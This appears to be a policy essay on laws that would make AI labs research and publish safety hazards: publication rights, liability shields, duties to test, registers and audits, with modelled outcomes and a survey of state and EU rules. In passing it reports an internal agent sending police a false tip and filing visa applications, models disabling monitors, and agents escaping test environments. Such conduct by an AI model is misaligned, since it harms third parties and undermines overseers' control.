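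A company that admitted to a leak also risked private lawsuits, which the EPA's leniency didn't prevent. Violations of reporting rules were generally less likely to lead to such lawsuits once the company had corrected and disclosed them. An AI lab could face the same problem if a regulator promised leniency but injured users and state attorneys general could still sue over the findings. The lab might then report many minor flaws and keep quiet about the serious ones. A publication right would counter that by letting researchers publish the serious findings themselves. But the lab could still avoid the studies that might produce them.

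Some companies may also have reported trivial violations to distract the EPA from worse ones. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected soon afterwards. Distraction could explain this, but the EPA could also have had good reason to trust those facilities more.

Later studies disagree about what makes companies disclose violations. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that hadn't used the policy but were caught breaking environmental law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. Large companies were more likely to use it, mostly for violations of reporting requirements. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities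 were more likely to disclose after recent enforcement action and when they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

Immunity may therefore have led to more disclosure, but disclosure is a poor measure of how hard companies looked for violations. A company could audit its pipes, find a leak and fix it without telling anyone, and none of these studies would count the audit. A company could also report a violation it had known about for years. Comparing how many audits companies ran before and after each state law took effect would be a better test, but Pfaff and Sanchirico list the laws without doing this.

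In an earlier theoretical paper, *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) propose encouraging companies to investigate themselves by tying fines to how much they investigated. For example, a regulator might have a 10% chance of detecting a violation that carries a $100,000 fine if the company doesn't audit, and a 40% chance if it does, because the audit leaves records. Auditing would then raise the expected fine from $10,000 to $40,000, which discourages it. If the regulator charged only $25,000 when an audit had helped it find the violation, the expected fine would be $10,000 either way. The company wouldn't have to report anything to qualify for the lower fine, so this approach would also work when a researcher published the finding first.

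### What hospitals did when lawsuits threatened

Hospitals have argued for decades over shielding reviews of medical errors from use in lawsuits, because a review can help both future patients and the lawyer of the patient who was harmed. Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, interviewed 35 people responsible for safety and legal risk at American hospitals and surveyed a national organisation of risk managers, receiving replies from 413 of its more than 5,000 members.

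Respondents said that hospitals had once hidden errors for fear of lawsuits, but had become more open with patients and among staff. Fewer than 5% said their hospital rarely or never used information from lawsuits to improve safety, and 81% said it at least sometimes reviewed testimony and documents from discovery for lessons. These answers are evidence against the idea that legal exposure stops an organisation from examining its failures. However, only about 8% of the members replied, and large hospitals were heavily overrepresented. Risk managers who care about safety may also have been more likely to answer.

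Schwartz's results on apologies allow a direct test of whether inadmissibility encourages hospitals to apologise. Many states forbid patients to use a hospital's apology as an admission of guilt. Most hospitals had a policy of apologising after unreasonable care, with or without this protection. The share was 84% among 171 hospitals in states with some protection and 80% among 35 hospitals in states without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the second group was so small that the survey could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

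Confidentiality seems to have mattered more. In South Carolina, a patient's lawyer could obtain nurses' reviews of an error but not doctors' reviews. The risk manager of one small hospital there said it did no nurse reviews, even though they could have been very useful. Two other hospitals had avoided discussing open lawsuits in detail until a federal program made their safety discussions confidential. These are clear examples of recording and studying less, though they come from only three hospitals.

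The protection that changed behavior was secrecy, which is a problem for combining a shield with publication. But those hospitals feared creating evidence for a lawsuit. If a nurse review had been public but unusable in court, the South Carolina hospital might have gone ahead with it. The apology results don't rule this out, since an apology reveals an error to one patient, while a review can set out in detail who was at fault.

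The University of Michigan's hospitals reduced their legal costs without waiting for legal protection for what they disclosed. From July 2001 they investigated possible errors, told patients what they had found and offered compensation when the hospital was to blame. When it wasn't, they explained why and fought the claim if necessary. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September 2007. Some researchers had predicted that disclosure would increase claims by alerting patients to errors they hadn't known about.

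New claims instead fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and discharges, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Liability costs fell by about 59% relative to the hospitals' revenue. Kachalia and colleagues caution that they can't show the program caused the improvement, because they had no comparison group and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period. They also didn't measure how many errors the hospitals investigated.

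If the program did cause much of the fall, hospitals had overestimated L, the loss from a bad finding becoming public. AI labs may be overestimating it too. But Michigan could identify each injured patient and offer compensation. A lab that discovers its chatbot has made some users more depressed may not know which ones, and a public admission could attract claims from many people whose depression had other causes.

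### Evidence that injured people need

A shield lowers a company's costs partly by making it harder for victims to win. Suppose a lab publishes a study showing that its chatbot doubles the risk of severe depression among heavy users. Under a broad rule of inadmissibility, a man who became severely depressed after months of heavy use couldn't show the study to a jury. As Wagner argues about toxic chemicals, the manufacturer's own research may be the only good evidence of what caused a slow or ambiguous injury. The man might be better off if the lab had kept the study secret and his lawyer had obtained it in discovery.

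He might also be worse off, because the lab might never have run a study that it knew an opponent could use against it. A narrower shield could reduce the conflict by barring the paper only as proof that the lab was at fault. The man could then use the paper to argue that the chatbot caused his illness, but he would need other evidence to prove fault. This would protect the lab less, since causation may be the hardest part of his case to prove.

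The law could also protect only findings that the company promptly allows to be published and acts on. If the law used the EPA's deadlines, a lab would have to report a hazard within 21 days and fix it within 60. A memo left unpublished for a year would get no protection, and neither would a paper that left out the worst results. The lab's lawyers would then have a reason to want damaging findings published, since unpublished ones would be more dangerous in court. If the researcher chose not to publish, the lab could publish the finding itself to get the protection.

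The shield would also have to stop covering new injuries once the deadline for repair had passed. Otherwise a lab could publish a paper about a dangerous product and go on selling it with less legal risk than a competitor that had never studied its own. But a deadline could discourage research into hazards that are hard to fix. It is easier for a lab to patch a flaw that lets users extract weapons advice than to stop lonely people from becoming attached to a chatbot. Managers might still prefer not to know about the attachment, because they would have only 60 days to fix something that nobody yet knows how to fix.

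### When a company pays regardless of fault

Strict liability could reduce the extra liability a lab faces for knowing about a hazard, without keeping any evidence from a jury. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of harm. Under a negligence rule, the victim has a 30% chance of proving that the lab was careless, and an internal study warning of the danger would raise that to 80%. The study therefore adds $5 million to the damages the lab can expect to pay. Under strict liability, the study adds nothing to those damages, because the lab owes $10 million whether or not it knew of the danger.

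Punitive damages can restore the penalty. If the study also gave the victim a 25% chance of winning $20 million in punitive damages, it would again add $5 million to the lab's expected cost. A legislature that wanted labs to investigate could bar punitive damages based on a hazard that the lab had published and was fixing on time, while still letting victims recover the cost of their injuries.

Under strict liability, a victim must still identify the lab and prove that its system caused the harm. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, writes that Anthropic apparently discovered the incidents only recently, while searching its logs. The police system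 had flagged the tip as spam, and nobody had processed the incomplete applications. If the incidents had caused serious harm, the search might have produced the only evidence connecting that harm to Anthropic. A lab would therefore still have a reason not to search its logs, even under strict liability.

Kahn reports growing support for strict liability as a way to restrain frontier AI, and compares it to the rule that a tiger's owner must pay if it hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took. He warns that it might not work, might curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that gives its model away has no sales from which to pay claims, and a lab that must pay for harm caused by its customers' products might prefer to build those products itself. These drawbacks could keep a legislature from adopting strict liability even though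 it would encourage research.

### The hundred studies with a shield

In the earlier calculation for a lab with 100 possible studies, the lab lost L = 40 whenever a finding became public. If lawsuits and fines made up half of this loss, and a shield removed them entirely, L would fall to 20. The lab would then run a study whenever knowing about the hazard was worth more than about 15.3 to it, compared with 27.3 without the shield.

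| Case | Studies run | Hazards found | Hazards made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discretion, no shield (L = 40) | 82 | 24.5 | 2.5 |
| Publication right, no shield (L = 40) | 32 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Publication right, shield removes a quarter of the loss (L = 30) | 47 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Publication right, shield removes half of the loss (L = 20) | 62 | 18.5 | 11.1 |

Halving L restores 30 of the 50 lost studies and nearly doubles the number of hazards the public hears about. The lab would still run 20 fewer studies than under discretion. To restore all 50, the shield would have to cut L by five-sixths, to about 6.7.

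A shield is unlikely to cut L that far, because it can't protect a company from bad press or from losing customers. It would have done little about the press coverage and comparisons with rivals that troubled Zuckerberg in 2021, though it might have mattered more once Meta's lawyers became involved in the company's research.

A shield could also backfire if it protected the lab from paying for the harm itself. Part of B, the value to the lab of knowing about a hazard, comes from the claims it avoids by fixing the problem before anyone is hurt. Suppose a broad immunity cut L to 20 but reduced B by a quarter for every study. The lab would run 49 studies instead of 62, and the public would learn of 8.8 hazards instead of 11.1. Limiting how a plaintiff can use a published finding is safer in this respect, because a lab that never investigated would still have to pay for the harm it caused.

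The 20 studies that labs still wouldn't run, with B between about 7 and 15, probably include much of the research on harms to people outside the company. Strict liability could raise B for some of them, but only where victims could show what hurt them.

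## Requiring the research and closing the ways around the right

A liability shield reduces the legal risk to a lab of knowing about a hazard, but the lab can still decide not to look for one. Lawmakers could also penalize labs that skip a study, leave it unrecorded, or give it to someone who can't publish.

### Making ignorance a breach

Under a duty to test, a company breaks the law if it doesn't investigate specified risks. For example, a statute might require every large lab to measure how often its models disable monitoring systems and whether heavy users of its chatbots become more isolated over six months.

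A duty to test would remove the incentive to avoid testing in Matthews and Postlewaite's model, where sellers avoided it because buyers could believe a seller who claimed to have no result. A lab that made this claim would be admitting that it had breached the duty. The duty would also reduce the problem seen in hospitals, where those that scanned more patients looked worse. If every lab had to run the same test on the same number of tasks, readers could compare the results fairly, and a lab would lose less by being the first to grant a publication right.

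The list of risks is hard to write, because a legislature can name only dangers that somebody has already thought of. A statute drafted in 2023 would probably not have mentioned a swarm of agents escaping a test environment to break into another company. A general duty to assess "serious risks" would avoid that problem, but each lab would then decide which risks were serious. Labs could also choose easy tests for the risks on the list. A regulator could set the number and difficulty of the tasks, but it would need enough expertise to revise the tests as models changed. Labs might also train their models to pass the tests.

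A register of studies would make it easier to notice research that never happened. Before starting a study, the researcher would tell an outside body the research question, the model to be studied and the number of planned tests, much as drug researchers register clinical trials. The outside body could keep the entry sealed for a year to protect the lab's plans. After that, anyone could ask why a registered study had produced no result.

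The register would be more useful if researchers entered each study when they proposed it, before a manager had approved it. A register of proposals would have shown whether Meta began refusing more studies of harm after the 2021 leak.

Managers could still discourage a proposal in conversation before anyone registered it. Researchers could also try an experiment informally and register it only if they liked the first results. That would be easier in AI than in medicine, because a small test of a model may take an afternoon. Requiring labs to register every such test would fill the register with trivial entries, but if the rule covered only large studies, a lab could split them into small ones. Plaintiffs' lawyers could also use the register to learn what had worried the company.

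### Keeping records that others can use

A lab that had to do the research could still keep fewer records of what it found, so a duty to test would need a duty to keep the protocol, the results and the reason for stopping any study early. New York came close to requiring part of this. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, a bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results, when reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

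New York later replaced that text with a version that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as aligned with California's law, which has no such rule. California requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from the documents they publish, but this doesn't cover results they never included in those documents.

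Detailed records matter more if researchers can use them. In the earlier example about written and spoken judgments, a publication right encouraged a lab to write its judgments down only if the researchers could support their claims with the test data. A rule on records could therefore let researchers keep using the logs from their own studies after they change teams. An independent custodian could hold a copy for those who leave the company. But the logs might contain stolen passwords, private conversations or weapons advice, so the custodian would need security nearly as strong as the lab's.

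Meta and the people suing it disagree about why it ended Mercury, its experiment with people who gave up Facebook for a week. A record of the reason, written when the project stopped, would have been better evidence than either side's account years later. But managers could write "change of priorities" on every such record, and an inspector would struggle to prove that they had another motive.

A duty to keep records could lead a lab to study less, because plaintiffs could demand the extra documents. Suppose the duty raised the lab's loss from publicity and lawsuits (L) from 40 to 44. In the hundred-study calculation, the lab would then run 26 studies under a publication right instead of 32. A lab can also avoid the duty by never starting a study, so a record-keeping duty would work much better alongside a duty to test.

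### A right that follows the research

If a publication right covers only employees, a lab has a reason to give sensitive studies to outsiders. A law could instead attach the right to the study, so that anyone who did a substantial part of the work could publish the findings, whoever paid them. Any contract term that prevented this would be void.

State legislators have differed on whether whistleblower protection should cover contractors. An Illinois bill, HB 3506, defines an employee to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who work on assessing critical risks. In California, late amendments to the AI safety bill SB 53 removed contractors from whistleblower protection, according to a legislative analysis.

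The right would also have to cover a lab's affiliates, the other companies under the same ownership. Otherwise, the lab could set up a subsidiary to do its most sensitive testing. California already counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large enough for its strictest rules, so lawmakers have experience writing rules that take a group of companies into account.

For studies run under legal privilege, the law could let researchers publish what they measured but not the legal advice they received, since courts already allow questions about the facts underlying a privileged report. For example, a researcher could publish the finding that a model disabled its monitor in 45 of 3,000 tasks, but not a lawyer's opinion of how a jury would react. The lab could respond by having lawyers draw all the conclusions, leaving the researcher with numbers and little explanation of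 them.

Contractors might rarely use the right to publish, because a testing firm that publishes an embarrassing report may not get another contract. A lab could also hire a foreign firm that a domestic court can't easily protect, though the law could penalise the lab for enforcing a secrecy clause anywhere.

Extending the right to contractors could also reduce research. In the earlier calculation, the lab would then run 32 studies instead of 73, although the public would hear of 5.7 hazards instead of 2.2. If the lab instead had a duty to test, with a penalty of 3 for each study it skipped, and contractors still couldn't publish, it would run 98 studies, give them all to the contractor and find 29.5 hazards, but the public would hear of only about 3. The duty to test and the extended right therefore depend heavily on each other.

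### Time to repair, redactions and dangerous findings

A company would have less reason to avoid research if it could fix a problem before the finding was published. Suppose a law allows 90 days for repairs, and a researcher reports a finding to the company on 1 March. The researcher could publish after 30 May, whether or not the company had finished the repair. The 90 days should start when the researcher reports the finding, because if they started when the company acknowledged the report, the company could delay publication indefinitely.

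If finishing a repair before publication cut the cost of publicity by a quarter, the lab in the calculation would run 47 studies instead of 32, the same as with a liability shield of that size. But no single waiting period suits every hazard, just as no single deadline does under a shield. An independent arbiter could allow one extension when attackers could exploit the finding, or shorten the period when the company was publicly contradicting its researcher's finding. A long wait also gives a company more time to pressure the researcher.

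Trade secrets need a separate rule. Under California's law, the developer chooses what to redact from its required publications, and it describes and explains each cut where it can safely do so. A publication right could give that choice to an arbiter, who would read the full paper and require the company to justify each cut within, say, two weeks. If the company missed the deadline, the researcher could publish everything.

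The reported leak about OpenAI's Astra illustrates the decisions the arbiter would face. The arbiter might let a researcher report that a new model revealed less of its reasoning, and by how much, but remove the explanation of how the design caused this. Other researchers would then know about the risk but have trouble checking its cause. METR's work at Anthropic would be harder to rule on, because the commercially valuable facts were often the evidence itself. An arbiter would also need technical knowledge, and most people who have it work for AI companies or hope to.

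Some findings would be dangerous to publish even after the company had fixed the problem. If a researcher discovered that a model could explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, the law could require a confidential report to a regulator instead of a paper. Companies would be tempted to label merely embarrassing findings as dangerous, so the regulator should decide which findings qualify. Because the regulator could suppress a report or fail to understand it, lawmakers could require the regulator to publish a notice naming the company and the general kind of hazard, which would at least let outsiders ask what had happened.

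### What current AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. All four deal with assessing risks and publishing information, and most also offer some protection to staff who report problems. New York and Illinois largely followed California's law.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

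These rules create only a weak duty to test. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds and checks its models against them, but the company chooses the thresholds and the tests. A company that promises fewer tests therefore has fewer commitments it could break, although a framework that promises very little would look bad next to a competitor's.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk mainly covers dangers that labs already have strong reasons to study, and it excludes much of the research that a publication right might discourage. It covers only foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of AI misbehavior or weapons assistance. A chatbot that slowly worsened the depression of 100,000 users wouldn't qualify.

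California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should deter a lab from hiding a test result while claiming that its model is safe. But a lab that never ran the test could more easily claim good faith, so the rule may slightly discourage testing. A court could still find that it was unreasonable to claim the model was safe without testing it.

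Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception sensibly avoids punishing a lab for running the evaluation, but it also means the state may never receive a separate report of what the lab found.

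Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. According to the California Legislature's analysis, earlier versions of the bill would have made this information public, and late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

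SB 53 protects employees who report a reasonable belief that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the law doesn't let the employee publish the finding. It also covers only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out a researcher who studies loneliness. Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not have qualified either, since METR is neither an authority nor part of OpenAI.

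Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described an annual independent audit requirement in the first version. The replacement dropped it, since DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that Illinois had the only AI law in the United States that required such an audit. The section headings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, don't mention staff protection, though employees may still be able to use the state's general whistleblower law.

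The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, repeats most of California's rules and adds an audit requirement that starts in January 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

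That audit could expose a lab that promised a test and never ran it. But the auditor mainly checks compliance with the framework, so a lab that never promised to study dependence on chatbots is unlikely to be faulted for not doing so. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois and New York give companies 72 hours to report an incident, far less than California does.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, although companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to assess systemic risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, and to send their reports to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks.

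| Rules | What a lab must assess | What it must publish | Where staff can safely report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Catastrophic risks, using a framework it writes itself | The framework and summaries of its assessments | The attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company |
| New York | Largely the same as California | Largely the same as California | No section on staff |
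| Illinois | The same as California, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | The same as California, plus the state's emergency agency |
| EU code | Systemic risks, if the lab signs | Summaries, where needed | Authorities |

None of these rules gives researchers a publication right. A separate EU directive on whistleblowers, adopted in 2019, comes closest. It protects workers who reveal a breach of certain EU laws to the public, usually after they have told the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or when the danger to the public is imminent. It wouldn't protect a researcher whose finding was alarming but didn't reveal a breach.

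Enforcement is also limited. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can seek the fines in each of the three states, though California separately lets covered employees sue over retaliation. California caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has the same limits as New York.

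A federal law could replace much of this. Wiblin writes that the draft bill Anthropic circulated would also have barred states from requiring independent evaluations, but that Anthropic now seems willing to let states set standards for evaluators. A bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

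If Congress overrode the state laws without creating similar duties, labs would regain most of their discretion. A national duty to test could be better than the state laws, since a lab couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. California's law doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a state publication right written the same way could be overridden too.

### When companies decide how the rules apply

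New York City's law on hiring software shows how a duty can fail when companies judge whether it covers them. Since July 2023, employers that screen job candidates with certain automated tools have had to obtain a yearly bias audit, post a summary and notify the candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does.

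In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell whether an employer that posted nothing had broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that a recruiter still made the real decision. The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

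AI labs couldn't easily escape California's law in that way, because revenue and computing power are much easier to measure than human discretion. But once the law covers them, labs still decide which risks to take seriously and how to test for them. A duty to test would have the same weakness as the hiring law if a lab could decide that its chatbot posed no risk of dependence and so needed no study.

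The EU's experience with social media shows that a company clearly covered by the law can still give little evidence that its safety measures work when it writes its own report. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks every year, including risks to children's health, and to take effective steps against them. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared reports by Meta and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits. The reports described many safety tools but gave little evidence that any of them worked.

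TikTok reported, for example, that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords. That number doesn't show whether the filters made the app safer. TikTok had much more useful internal figures, which showed that about 1.5% of users had turned on reminders to take a break, while daily time-limit reminders, which were on by default, reached between 77% and 91%. The company had good evidence that a safety tool reaches far more people when they don't have to turn it on themselves.

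TikTok's managers had also set a limit on how well its screen-time tools could work, accepting a drop of up to 5% in the time minors and excessive users spent on the app. For a teenager who used it four hours a day, that meant at most 12 minutes less. An employee warned that testing the tools on these users could cost advertising revenue.

Meta had similar data. Before launching its own break reminders, it predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use them, and only 0.4% turned them on. Meta promoted its parental supervision tools in its EU reports without saying how many families used them. According to a figure from the lawsuits, 0.38% of young American Instagram users were enrolled.

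These companies had measured how their tools performed but left the results out of their reports. A researcher with a publication right could have published the 0.4% figure while Meta was promoting the tool. Meta would probably still have collected the figure, because companies routinely track which features people use. But it might have been less willing to run a separate study of whether the reminders improved teenagers' sleep.

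Outside auditors didn't solve the problem. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that neither an earlier TikTok assessment nor the audit of it considered whether the screen-time tools worked. The institute's later *Measuring Risk* series reached a similar conclusion about Snap and YouTube, and blamed a lack of motivation and transparency rather than a lack of technical capacity. Illinois's auditors could repeat this failure if they confirm that a lab followed its procedures without checking whether the procedures found anything.

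The comparison has limits. Most of the documents came from people suing the companies, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to respond. Many of the figures concern American users, and some are several years old. Regulators can also act on a poor report. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, and it also criticized the company's risk assessment.

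### The hundred studies with a penalty

The earlier calculation can show how much a duty to test might help. The lab has the same 100 possible studies, with B, the value to the lab of knowing about a hazard, still spread evenly from 0 to 40. It now also expects to pay a penalty F for each study it skips, so it runs a study if

0.3B − 1 − 0.3rL > −F

A penalty of 3 lowers by 10 the value of B at which a study becomes worthwhile. Under a publication right, where a finding has a 0.6 chance (r) of becoming public, that threshold falls from about 27.3 to 17.3. The table also includes a liability shield that halves L to 20.

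| Case | Studies run | Hazards found | Hazards made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discretion | 82 | 24.5 | 2.5 |
| Discretion, penalty of 3 | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Publication right | 32 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Publication right, penalty of 1 | 40 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Publication right, penalty of 3 | 57 | 17 | 10.2 |
| Publication right, penalty of 3 and shield | 87 | 26 | 15.6 |

With the right and the penalty, the public learns of about four times as many hazards as when the lab has discretion, but the lab finds fewer. Adding the shield makes both numbers higher than under discretion. Someone who cared only about what the lab knew would prefer the second row, where the lab must do the research but can keep the results private.

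Bringing the lab back to 82 studies would take a penalty of 6 without a shield, but only 2.4 with one. A lawmaker who can't get a large fine through the legislature could therefore achieve much the same result by combining a smaller fine with a shield.

Current fines are small by this standard. If one unit is a million dollars, California's maximum fine is 1 unit, and the expected penalty is lower because the state wouldn't catch every violation. The $3 million fine for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is an expected penalty of 1.5 units if the state catches half of them. These laws also don't fine a lab for skipping a study that its own framework never promised.

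In the table, a lab forced to run a study does it properly. Suppose it can instead satisfy the regulator with a token study that costs 0.2 and has only a 0.03 chance of finding the hazard. Under a publication right and a penalty of 3, the lab would run all 100 studies, but only 33 would be genuine. It would find 11.8 hazards, of which 7.1 would become public. The duty would triple the number of studies but increase the number of hazards found by only about a quarter, so counting studies would overstate the duty's effect.

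The shield holds up better against this kind of evasion because it makes the lab more willing to find hazards. With the shield added, 63 of the 100 studies would be genuine, and the lab would find 19.9 hazards, of which 11.9 would become public. When a regulator can't tell a good study from a bad one, most of the improvement comes from the shield.

A regulator could also repeat some of the tests. Suppose it repeated one study in five and imposed a fine of 10 ($10 million) whenever it found that the original was a token effort. Without a shield, the lab would then run 51 genuine studies and find 16.8 hazards, of which 10.1 would become public, almost as many as if token studies were impossible. This assumes the regulator can reliably recognise a token study, which it could do only if the lab had kept records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. California's legislators removed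 a maximum fine of the same size from their bill.
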